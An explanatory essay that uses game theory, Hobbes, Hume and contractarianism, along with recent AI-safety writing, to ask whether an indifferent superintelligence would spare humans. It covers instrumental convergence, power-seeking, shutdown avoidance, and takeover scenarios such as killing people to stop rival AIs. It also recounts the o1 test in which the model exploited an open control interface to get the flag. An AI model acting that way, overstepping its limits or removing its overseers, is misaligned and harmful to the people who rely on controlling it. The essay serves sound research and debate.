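# Would game theory stop a superintelligence from destroying bystanders?

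## What does the claim say, and what would it mean for game theory to constrain anyone?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, including strategy and engineering. None exists yet, but the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a human can, and many researchers expect much stronger ones to follow. Such a system might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. People and states often spare one another because they need each other's cooperation or fear each other's response. On one view, a superintelligence would not need or fear humans, so it would have no reason to leave them alive, whatever it wanted.

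"Wanted" here means only that the system reliably picks actions that bring about some outcomes and not others, as a chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) is one of the fullest statements of the claim. This position paper, from a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opposes building superintelligence with anything like present methods. It predicts that a superintelligence without worthwhile goals would use the planet in ways that humans could not survive, much as builders disregard the crabgrass on a construction site. The AI would be indifferent to people, giving their welfare no weight, positive or negative. Most people would be bystanders, neither its targets nor its rivals, whose lives and resources happened to be where it was acting.

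In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) treats the claim as the conventional wisdom, on which the AI "would simply take what it wants". Thompson then argues against it with models in which the AI often does better by leaving humans productive. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the premise that a powerful AI would use its power against human welfare. Both the claim and these criticisms of it appeal to incentives.

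### When game theory restrains anyone

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices in situations where what each party gets depends partly on what the others do. It describes these choices but does not enforce anything. It starts from payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each outcome serves an agent's goals, whatever those goals are. A parent's payoffs may rise with a child's happiness, and a machine's may rise with the number of paperclips in the world. Game theory therefore cannot supply a motive that the payoffs lack. It can show that an agent with given motives does better by holding back, but only where other parties' responses change what the agent gets.

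The claim is that a superintelligence would have no more reason to consider how humans might respond than a builder has to consider how crabgrass might respond. Someone who wants to put a garage on a neighbour's lawn has to think about the neighbour, who may sue, call the police or refuse to help in future. The crabgrass can do nothing to change the cost of the garage, so if the builder had only the crabgrass to deal with, building the garage would be an engineering problem with one decision-maker.

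The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of interdependent choice, and *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) applies it to the same worry. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both inform, each gets 1. If only one informs, the informer gets 5 and the other gets 0. Informing gives the higher payoff whether the other suspect stays silent (5 instead of 3) or informs (1 instead of 0). Both informing is therefore the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Yet both suspects would prefer the outcome in which both stay silent.

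Repetition can change this. Suppose the suspects expect to face the same choice again and again, and each stays silent until the other informs, then informs in every later round. A suspect who betrays the other now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Whether betrayal is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round's payoff counts relative to this round's. With these payoffs, neither suspect gains by informing first if the discount factor is 0.5 or more. The discount factor can also account for doubt about whether there will be a next round, since a payoff that may never arrive is worth less today.

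This kind of cooperation breaks down when the players know which round is last. In Levinson's example, ten rounds remain. Both suspects inform in the tenth because they have no future cooperation to protect. Each can foresee this in the ninth, so cooperating then would bring no later reward, and they inform in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This matters for an AI whose power is growing, because it may be able to foresee a date after which humans can no longer help or harm it.

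The two suspects have the same leverage, which is the ability to make another party better or worse off depending on how it treats you. They also have the same outside option, which is what a party can get without the other's cooperation (here, 1 a round). Humans and a superintelligence would not be equal in these ways, so an example with unequal parties is more useful.

### What the stronger party gets afterwards

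Suppose a stronger party can either spare a weaker one or take everything it has. Sparing yields 3 a year, starting now, from trade, tribute or whatever else the two do together. Taking yields 10 now and P a year from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.9, 3 next year is worth 2.7 now, 3 the year after is worth 2.43, and so on. Sparing is therefore worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, and taking is worth 10 + 0.9P ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 9P. Taking is worth more when P exceeds about 2.2.

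| P, the yearly payoff after taking | A situation that could produce it | Value of taking (sparing is worth 30) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Survivors or their allies keep hitting back | −8 |
| 0 | The spoils are worthless without the weaker party's work | 10 |
| 2 | The taker runs what it took, but badly | 28 |
| 3 | The taker gets as much alone as it did from dealing | 37 |
| 5 | The taker puts the spoils to better use and shares nothing | 55 |

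The numbers are invented, and the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. It depends on P, the stronger party's outside option once it has taken from the weaker one. Among humans, two things keep P low. The first is punishment by the victim or someone else, provided the punisher would really carry it out. The second is that most of what people want from each other has to be produced afresh every year, and people who have been killed or dispossessed do not produce it. Overwhelming power stops victims from hitting back, and if it includes the ability to do every job better than they could, the stronger party loses nothing by their absence.

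In ordinary dealings, patient parties cooperate more because they care more about what they would lose later, but here the effect of patience depends on P. In the example above, sparing is the better choice only if the discount factor is at least 7 ÷ (10 − P), which is 0.7 when P is 0 and about 0.88 when P is 2. When P reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Above 3, more patience favours taking. With a discount factor of 0.99 and P at 5, sparing is worth 300 and taking is worth 505. A superintelligence's patience is therefore reassuring only if P is low, as it is in Thompson's models because what the AI takes is mostly the product of continuing human work.

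Leverage can also backfire, because a party facing it can remove whoever holds it instead of making concessions. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. This may be the most serious leverage humans would have left, but the essay argues that the AI would probably find it easier to remove them than to build everything to withstand whatever they might produce next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the same argument.

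In the example, suppose that leaving the weaker party alive carries a 5 percent chance each year that it will produce a rival that permanently ends the stronger party's income. The value of the stream of 3 a year then falls from 30 to about 21, and taking becomes the better choice once P exceeds about 1.2. A threat can protect the weaker party only if it survives the attack it is meant to deter. Nuclear weapons on hidden submarines can survive such an attack, but a capacity to build rival AIs later would be lost when its owners were killed.

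### Older versions of the argument

This reasoning is at least as old as Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and some 3,100 heavy infantry to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In Thucydides' account of the debate between the Athenian envoys and the island's leaders, the Athenians decline to discuss whether their demand for submission is just because, they say, right "is only in question between equals in power".

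The Melians therefore argue from Athens's own interest. They say that Athens may one day fall and want the fairness it now denies to Melos, and that every neutral state will see what happened and become an enemy. With both arguments, they are trying to persuade the Athenians that P is lower than they think. The envoys answer that they accept the risk of a fall and are not worried about the mainland neutrals. They are worried about their own subjects, who would read mercy to a weak island as fear. An audience can therefore give a state a reason to be harsh as well as a reason to show restraint.

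Athens also needed things from others. Its envoys said openly that they would gain by sparing Melos, which they wanted as a tribute-paying ally. The Melians refused, the Athenians besieged them, and after the surrender Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens lost the war twelve years later, so the Melians had been right that its power might not last, but this had not helped them.

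Thomas Hobbes based his political theory in *Leviathan* (1651) on the absence of such gaps between individuals. He argued that people differ in strength, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is safe alone, so everyone has reason to accept a common authority. He also wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes used this argument to explain God's dominion over humanity, but it also applies to a peace founded on mutual danger when one party is no longer in danger.

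A century later, David Hume treated the two halves of the claim, having nothing to fear from others and needing nothing from them, in separate thought experiments. He argues in *Of Justice*, section 3 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to those who keep them. He then imagines rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concludes that humans would owe these creatures no justice, and that the creatures would hold their possessions only by human permission. He also imagines a being that can supply all its own needs and has no dealings with others. Forbearance would never guide such a being's conduct, because it would serve no purpose.

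Hume says that the laws of humanity, meaning ordinary compassion, would still bind people to give those creatures "gentle usage". This restraint depends on what the strong care about, not on anything the weak can do. His own examples suggest that it is unreliable. He thinks the passage plainly describes how humans stand to animals, and he adds that Europeans, tempted by their superiority to see Native Americans in the same light, threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". An indifferent superintelligence would, by definition, lack even the compassion those Europeans were capable of.

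David Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the modern theory that takes mutual advantage most seriously. Gauthier set out to show that agents with no concern for each other would still accept moral rules, because each does better when they all keep their agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the approach back to Hobbes and cites another defender, Jan Narveson, for the two motives behind it, which are again fear and need: others can prey on us, and we can all gain by cooperating.

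Gauthier treated morality as the result of a bargain. The most a party can gain from bargaining is the difference between its best possible deal and what it would get with no agreement. Each proposal requires a party to give up some share of that gain, and rational parties choose the proposal that makes the largest share any party gives up as small as possible. If a party's best deal is worth 5 and having no deal is worth 1, then settling for 3 gives up 2 of a possible gain of 4, or one half. If the same party can get 5 without a deal, it has nothing to gain from bargaining.

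To keep conquest from setting the starting point, Gauthier added the condition that nobody may bring to the bargain gains won by making others worse off. His reason was that people will not reliably comply with a bargain that began in coercion, but this doesn't matter to a party that can get what it wants without anyone's compliance. He also proposed that rational agents would train themselves to keep agreements with others of the same disposition, even when they could gain by cheating, but this helps only those who have something to offer. In 2013 he replaced the bargaining model with one in which the parties look for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, but they are still dividing the gains from cooperation.

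Critics of such theories have long objected that they leave out anyone who can neither contribute nor disrupt, such as animals and some severely disabled people. Stark notes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that even John Rawls, whose theory rests on respect for persons, accepted Hume's idea that justice applies only among those equal in ability. This objection is serious against an account of morality but has no force against a forecast, because a theory that is a repellent guide to how the strong should behave can still correctly predict how an agent without compassion would behave.

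One reply to the critics that bears directly on superintelligence is Andrew Cohen's proposal for bringing animals under the contract, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bob makes a deal with Jane only if she also respects the interests of his dog, Rosko. Rosko can neither offer Jane anything nor threaten her, but she now has a reason not to harm him. Julia Tanner pointed out in response that Rosko's safety depends on what Bob happens to care about, and Bob may give up that safety when it conflicts with something he wants more.

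### The premises

The claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to spare anyone needs five premises:

1. The superintelligence has overwhelming power. Humans can neither stop it nor punish it, and it can do without their work.
2. No rival strong enough to matter would act on humans' behalf.
3. Its goals are of a kind that more resources always serve. Many writers defend this by appeal to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means.
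4. It has no concern for humans, not even a slight one.
5. Humans use something it could use, such as land, energy or sunlight, or their bodies are themselves useful material.

The premises about overwhelming power and the absence of a protector are about power, and they make P high. The absence of a protector is also partly about other agents' motives. A strong rival that was indifferent to humans might hold the first superintelligence in check without protecting anyone. To be a protector, it would have to care about humans, like Bob. The premises about resource-hungry goals and lack of concern are about the superintelligence's own motives. The last premise is mostly about the physical world, although which matter counts as useful depends on the superintelligence's goals.

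A superintelligence that nothing could stop would not necessarily destroy humanity, though arguments about superintelligence often slide from "nothing could stop it" to "it would do it". Changing the motives in the worked example can reverse the result without changing the balance of power. In the last row of the table, P is 5 and taking is worth 55. If the stronger party also valued the weaker one's survival at more than 2.5 a year, sparing it would be worth more than 55, so the stronger party would spare it without being forced to. If the stronger party already had all the resources its goals could use, both the 10 and the P would be worth nothing to it. A superintelligence in that position would have nothing to gain by destroying humanity, even if it had overwhelming power.

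## Why would purposes nobody can foresee endanger those who merely stand nearby?

A weak chess player can confidently predict that a strong program will win, but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses this comparison to answer the objection that nobody can say anything about what a superintelligence would do. But the prediction about chess depends on knowing the program's goal, and nobody knows what goals a misaligned superintelligence would have. An argument that it would harm bystanders therefore has to rely on something that most of its possible goals have in common.

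The usual argument starts from two theses that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still aim only to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. All of these would help the superintelligence compute pi, since it could compute more digits with more computers and would compute none if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it for another task.

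In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) had already argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could in principle remove these tendencies, but giving the system a final goal that looks harmless would not be enough.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones training would produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in the essay *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips but thinks this would be "a nontrivial achievement". He says intelligence and goals normally diverge that much only when someone has made an effort to separate them. The thesis still works as a reply to the comforting thought that anything intelligent enough would see that killing people is wrong and so would not do it, but his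 objection does count against treating every possible goal as equally likely.

### An agent in a world of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to show how an agent could threaten people without having any goal that concerns them. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. The agent has a pool of resources, which can include matter, energy and technology. At each step it divides these resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action changes the state of its region and may use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of every region and chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the highest total score.

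The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns that region the same value whatever happens there. If humans live in such a region, the agent's only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses, plus extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make but later produce more.

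If the human region offers a cheap lunch that borrows only what the agent would otherwise leave idle, taking it cannot lower the agent's total, so at least one of its best plans gathers resources there. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without resources from the human one. If those resources would let it do better than *u*, every best plan gathers them. An agent that cares somewhat about the human region may still do this. If the most it could gain or lose from the region's own state is Δ*u*, it gathers resources there whenever doing so would bring the total from the other regions above *u* + Δ*u*.

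They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and destroys the bit for good, or it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent cares about region A, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region B, where the humans live. If it leaves B alone, it has to burn two of A's bits to get the energy to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all of B, it can turn A into 1111 and score 4, whether or not the pattern in B mattered to someone else.

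Now suppose leaving B untouched is worth 1 to the agent. Burning B is still better, by 4 to 3. If leaving B untouched is worth 3, the agent spares it, by 5 to 4.

An agent can also care about B in the wrong way. If it wants 1s in B as well as in A, it converts B's bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Either way, the inhabitants lose the pattern they had. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent would endanger people whether or not it has its own plans for the place where they live.

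The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere doesn't protect humanity, because the agent can strip the other regions and the human one too. It will strip the human region if that yields more resources than stripping it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth plainly meets this condition. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the gain would be small, but the agent in this model would take even a small gain.

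The theorems establish only that the agent would do something in the human region that yields resources, and buying ore from the inhabitants would count. It would kill them for resources only if killing gained it more than anything else it could do there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect trade to last only while it brings in more than force would.

The model also makes taking resources unusually easy. The agent can foresee the results of its actions and take unlimited steps without penalty, so even a small gain is worth pursuing, however long it takes. Its authors acknowledge that no real system could maximise so perfectly, but they think a powerful system that came close would behave similarly if it could find a way. The model shows that an agent need not be hostile to do harm, since a maximiser with no stake in a place still has reason to strip it. It gives no evidence that a real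 AI would be a maximiser of this kind.

### From indifference to death

Soares applies the same reasoning to Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An indifferent AI might kill people by using living things as fuel or raw material. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI could also leave people's bodies alone but freeze Earth by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere.

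The AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks this would be easier than monitoring them, because they would keep trying to defeat the monitoring. Even an AI that already had all the resources its goals could use might have this motive, since a rival could take them away. But this is a reason to disarm people, and killing them is only one way to do that. A commenter on the essay points out that a society that already used AI machines everywhere would need very few resources to give every human several AI guards.

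Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that pollution and climate damage from rapid industrial growth were a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. Waste heat alone could be enough to kill people. Humanity uses energy at roughly one six-thousandth of the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight, and nearly all the energy humanity uses ends up as heat. If an industrial economy running on fuel or fusion doubled its energy use every year, it would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun after about thirteen years, and the surface would be too hot for people long before then.

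Christiano still thinks an AI is less likely to kill people through sheer indifference than for other reasons. He thinks weak AIs might kill many people while taking over, or AIs at war with each other might seize what humans need. An AI might also have a goal that concerns Earth in particular, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

### Would more resources always help?

The agent in the model has a use for more resources whenever a higher total is possible. Yudkowsky gives reasons for expecting this of real systems in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on MIRI's website. His main example is o1, an AI model that OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The AI scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had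 left open by mistake. It tried to repair the program, and when that failed, it started a new copy with a command that printed the hidden text.

Yudkowsky attributes this to the way OpenAI trained the model. The company rewarded chains of reasoning that led to correct answers to difficult questions, which strengthened habits such as looking for errors, backtracking and trying another approach. He expects training on harder problems to produce more of this tenacity. AI companies say they want to do things like cure cancer, and a system that gave up easily would be no use for that.

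He makes a similar point about Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn. This behaviour comes from a general search for winning positions, not from passion. A version that gave away a pawn or two once a win was certain would be no simpler to build.

These are better examples of persistence than of goals that can never be satisfied. o1 went to unusual lengths to get one piece of text, which was all the task required. Stockfish competes for pawns because they affect its chance of winning, but after checkmate another queen would make no difference. A system could relentlessly pursue a goal that takes very little to satisfy.

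Yudkowsky argues against counting on an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Even if most superintelligences were easygoing, a single ambitious one could use up the sunlight. He adds that the unambitious people we know are weak evidence, because nobody has ever offered them the universe.

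The argument from profit is only partly convincing. Companies want AIs that persist with difficult tasks but stop when the task is done. A product that took over its customers' computers to do a slightly better job would fail commercially. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to seek persistence within limits. Making those limits hold in a superintelligence is an alignment problem, and the profit motive does not guarantee that they can solve it.

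Yudkowsky's more technical reply is about satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He argues that a satisficing AI might build a second AI that maximises, since doing so would be good enough and might take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection. A satisficer could do this without violating its goal, but it could equally well choose one of the many harmless plans that are good enough. Its choice would depend on how it searched for plans.

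A modest goal can also lead to extreme measures if the agent maximises its chance of success. In an example from *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an AI has to keep a cup on a table for a week. It might rearrange the solar system to reduce the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. The modest goal would restrain the AI only if it stopped caring about such tiny improvements or had to give up something else it cared about to get them.

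One such drawback is delay. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or dismantling people for their atoms would be irrational, because it would delay the milk.

An agent that cares mainly about the near future has a similar reason to avoid a fight. If a fight loses an agent 5 units now and gains it 1 unit in every later period, fighting is worthwhile only when the agent's discount factor is above 5/6. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models agents that humans may shut down, and likewise finds that those that discount the future heavily do not confront humans, even when the risk of shutdown is considerable.

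Impatience can also endanger bystanders. Christiano lists it among the reasons an AI might kill people, because an AI in a hurry to spread into space would not want to slow down. Whether impatience protects or endangers bystanders depends on whether harming them or sparing them takes longer.

Aversion to risk also depends on circumstances. A cautious AI has reason not to fight humans while they still have a chance of winning. Once it has overwhelming power, a fight carries little risk, and the main danger left may be that humans will build a rival, so the same caution could become a reason to get rid of them. Goals that concern only one place leave bystanders safe if that place is a distant asteroid, but not necessarily if it is a data centre, as in Christiano's example.

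### How much can follow from ignorance?

In his main argument, Gallow represents our ignorance of a superintelligence's goals by imagining one, called Sia, whose desires are assigned at random. Every complete way the world could turn out gets its own value, and no outcome is more likely than another to get a high one. Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Dismantling humanity and leaving it alone lead to different sets of possible futures, and random desires are no more likely to favour one set than the other.

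This doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because their agent is different. It has no preference about what happens in the human region or how it gets its resources, whereas Sia might have a preference about anything. If she wants digits of pi, she might also dislike interrupting her calculations to take people apart. Extremely few random Sias would value every possible human fate exactly the same.

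Neither picture describes a trained system well. Training is unlikely to give an AI a separate random attitude to every possible history of the universe. It seems more likely to produce goals about some things and little or no preference about many others, and the argument from convergence is stronger for such goals than Gallow's result suggests. But not knowing an AI's goals doesn't justify assuming that human welfare would be among the things it had no preference about.

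Gallow does find that random desires make Sia somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve her desires in many situations, and to keep further choices available. Suppose she can take only one of ten prizes, offered one a day. She will probably decline the first, since there is a 90 percent chance that she prefers one of the other nine.

An agent that prefers to have more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game in which the player can take a safe option and make no more choices, or play Russian roulette and choose again if they live. All else being equal, Sia is likely to play roulette. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that abandoning a goal does not in itself count as failing to take the means to it. If they are right,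 rationality alone does not require an agent to protect its goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a less sceptical conclusion. Tarsney's agents also have random goals, but they care only about final outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for each outcome, that it can bring about. If one option makes possible everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But real options usually open some possibilities and close others, and then we may not be able to tell which gives more power without knowing the agent's goals.

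Tarsney shows this with a choice between two options. If there are ten equally likely outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule one out, which raises the probability of each of the others to 1/9, or raise the probability of one to 1/4, which lowers each of the others to 1/12.

| The agent's values | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
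| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can say which choice gives more power in general.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive, whatever their goals, unless gaining it required a great sacrifice or their prospects were already excellent. The claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to spare humans assumes that it has overwhelming power, so the claim concerns the case where convergence is most predictive.

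Even then, the prediction is only that the agent would want power, and the danger to bystanders depends on how it would use that power. Tarsney points out that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense, although it often does when they want different things. An agent that could get rid of people at any time would also lose options by doing so, because it could not bring them back.

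Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent indifferent to people would not be held back by concern for them. Thorstad's example is therefore more a reason to ask for evidence that a superintelligence would be indifferent than an objection to what follows from indifference.

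He also criticises arguments that count possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain models, most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the available states favour keeping options open. Being switched off leaves no options, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In a simplified case, a patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If the values are assigned at random, being switched off has the highest value one time in ten.

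Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. With 91 dream states and the other nine, a harmless state would be best 91 percent of the time. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by building one. But if a clever agent would realise that all 91 dream states are effectively the same, we can't predict what it would do by counting states.

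Thorstad concludes that the case for power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how an AI learns and what it learns from. Other philosophers are more worried. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that AIs might have no motive to accumulate extreme power, and judges that the argument from convergence "should at least be taken seriously". Tarsney says a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. None of this supports near certainty. If we knew that a superintelligence's goals always benefited from more resources and gave no weight to people, we could predict harm without knowing whether it wanted digits of pi or paperclips. But anyone unsure whether its goals have those features should also be unsure about the harm.

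Yudkowsky has another argument that could turn this uncertainty into confidence. He says that goals with limits on space, time and effort are more complicated than goals without them, so if training gave an AI a hundred wants, at least one would probably have no limits. The AI could then always do slightly better with more energy. If each want independently had a 3 percent chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one unlimited want would be about 95 percent.

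But the same arithmetic applies to wants that would protect people. If each want also had a 3 percent chance of including some concern for people's survival, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one did. An AI with both kinds of want would be like the agent that valued leaving region B untouched. It would spare people if it valued their survival more than the resources it could gain by harming them, and we cannot know which it would value more without knowing its goals.

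## How much would a superintelligence give up by sparing humanity?

The more an AI could gain by harming people, the more it would have to care about them to spare them. Suppose that by sparing humanity, the AI would lose a fraction *c* of everything it could otherwise achieve, and that it values human survival at *v* on the same scale. It would spare humanity if *v* is greater than *c*.

An AI would have to care about humans a great deal to spare them if *c* is one in ten, but almost any concern would be enough if *c* is one in a trillion. If *v* is exactly zero, though, the AI has reason to harm them for any *c* above zero. Writers who expect a superintelligence to leave humans alone tend to stress how small *c* is, while their opponents tend to reply that *v* is zero, and both claims could be true.

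### The price of sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with energy collectors, and estimates how much sunlight it would give up by leaving a gap for the light that falls on Earth. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres and is a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. It blocks an area of π*R*², and at that distance the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth therefore catches *R*²/(4*d*²) of the light, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

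Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare humanity with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no.

Earth moves, so a gap this small would have to move with it, and collectors would have to keep shifting out of the way. A simpler design would leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. This band would be 2*R* wide and 2π*d* long, covering *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. It would let through nearly 100,000 times as much sunlight as the moving gap.

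Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is 1.4 million kilometres wide. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a hole that left the whole solar disc visible from Earth would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across. It would let out about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, nearly all of which would miss Earth. The AI would have to build a second layer of collectors beyond Earth's orbit to catch most of that light and bring the loss close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

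People could be kept alive without lighting the whole planet. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. That figure excludes the energy lost in producing food, as well as the energy needed for heating, machines and every other species. Humanity already uses roughly 25 times as much energy in other ways.

| What the AI leaves for humans | Main assumption | Share of the Sun's output | The same share of $170 billion |
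|---|---|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts | People need only the energy their bodies burn | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| A gap that follows Earth | The AI collects all the light that misses Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A fixed gap along Earth's orbit | The Sun is a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | About $7 million |

Readers of *The Sun is big* on the forum LessWrong objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that the comparison shows only that Arnault's wealth lets him spend $77 on anything he wants but doesn't make him want any particular thing. If he spent $77 each on aims picked at random, he would run out of money before reaching three billion, and there are far more possible aims than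 that.

Another reader replied that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more modest request than asking for a gift. This makes sparing humanity a less arbitrary aim, since the AI has to do something about people who are already there, but it doesn't show that the AI would care what happened to them. A third reader imagined every earlier generation of AIs demanding an Earth of its own, so that granting one request would invite countless others. But even with a million of the smaller gaps, the AI would still lose only about 0.05 percent of the Sun's output.

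We can therefore use the size of the Solar System to estimate *c*, but not *v*. Yudkowsky adds that if engineers could make an AI care about humans, human survival would hardly depend on the Solar System being large, because a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would keep everyone alive.

### The price of waiting

An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would have far more at stake than the Sun. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that the stars within reach of a civilisation starting from Earth give out 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that total, so time would matter much more to such an AI than sunlight would.

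Soares emphasises speed in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI that burned the biosphere for energy could think faster or build its probes sooner. The probes could then reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of range.

Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, even light leaving Earth today could never reach some galaxies. By Ord's figures, the region still within reach has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, on a scale that allows for the expansion, and the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three of the region's 20 billion galaxies become unreachable each year.

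Christiano, replying to Soares, guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by "more like a month than a year", because the AI would have to hold back industry on Earth to limit the damage to the climate. He thinks MIRI's picture of extremely rapid progress would imply a delay of hours or days. If the AI loses a few doublings of its industry by holding back, then faster doubling means a shorter delay.

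A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $3. Christiano guesses that the total gain from killing humans is between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. At Ord's rate, a delay of less than two days would lose the smaller amount, and a delay of five years would lose the larger.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives similar estimates. Redwood thinks the AI's main loss from keeping humans alive would be a delay, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. It estimates that preserving Earth's environment would use less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use a trillionth.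 The options that use the fewest resources leave out much of what people would want to keep, and Redwood counts scanning people in this way as killing them if they would object to it.

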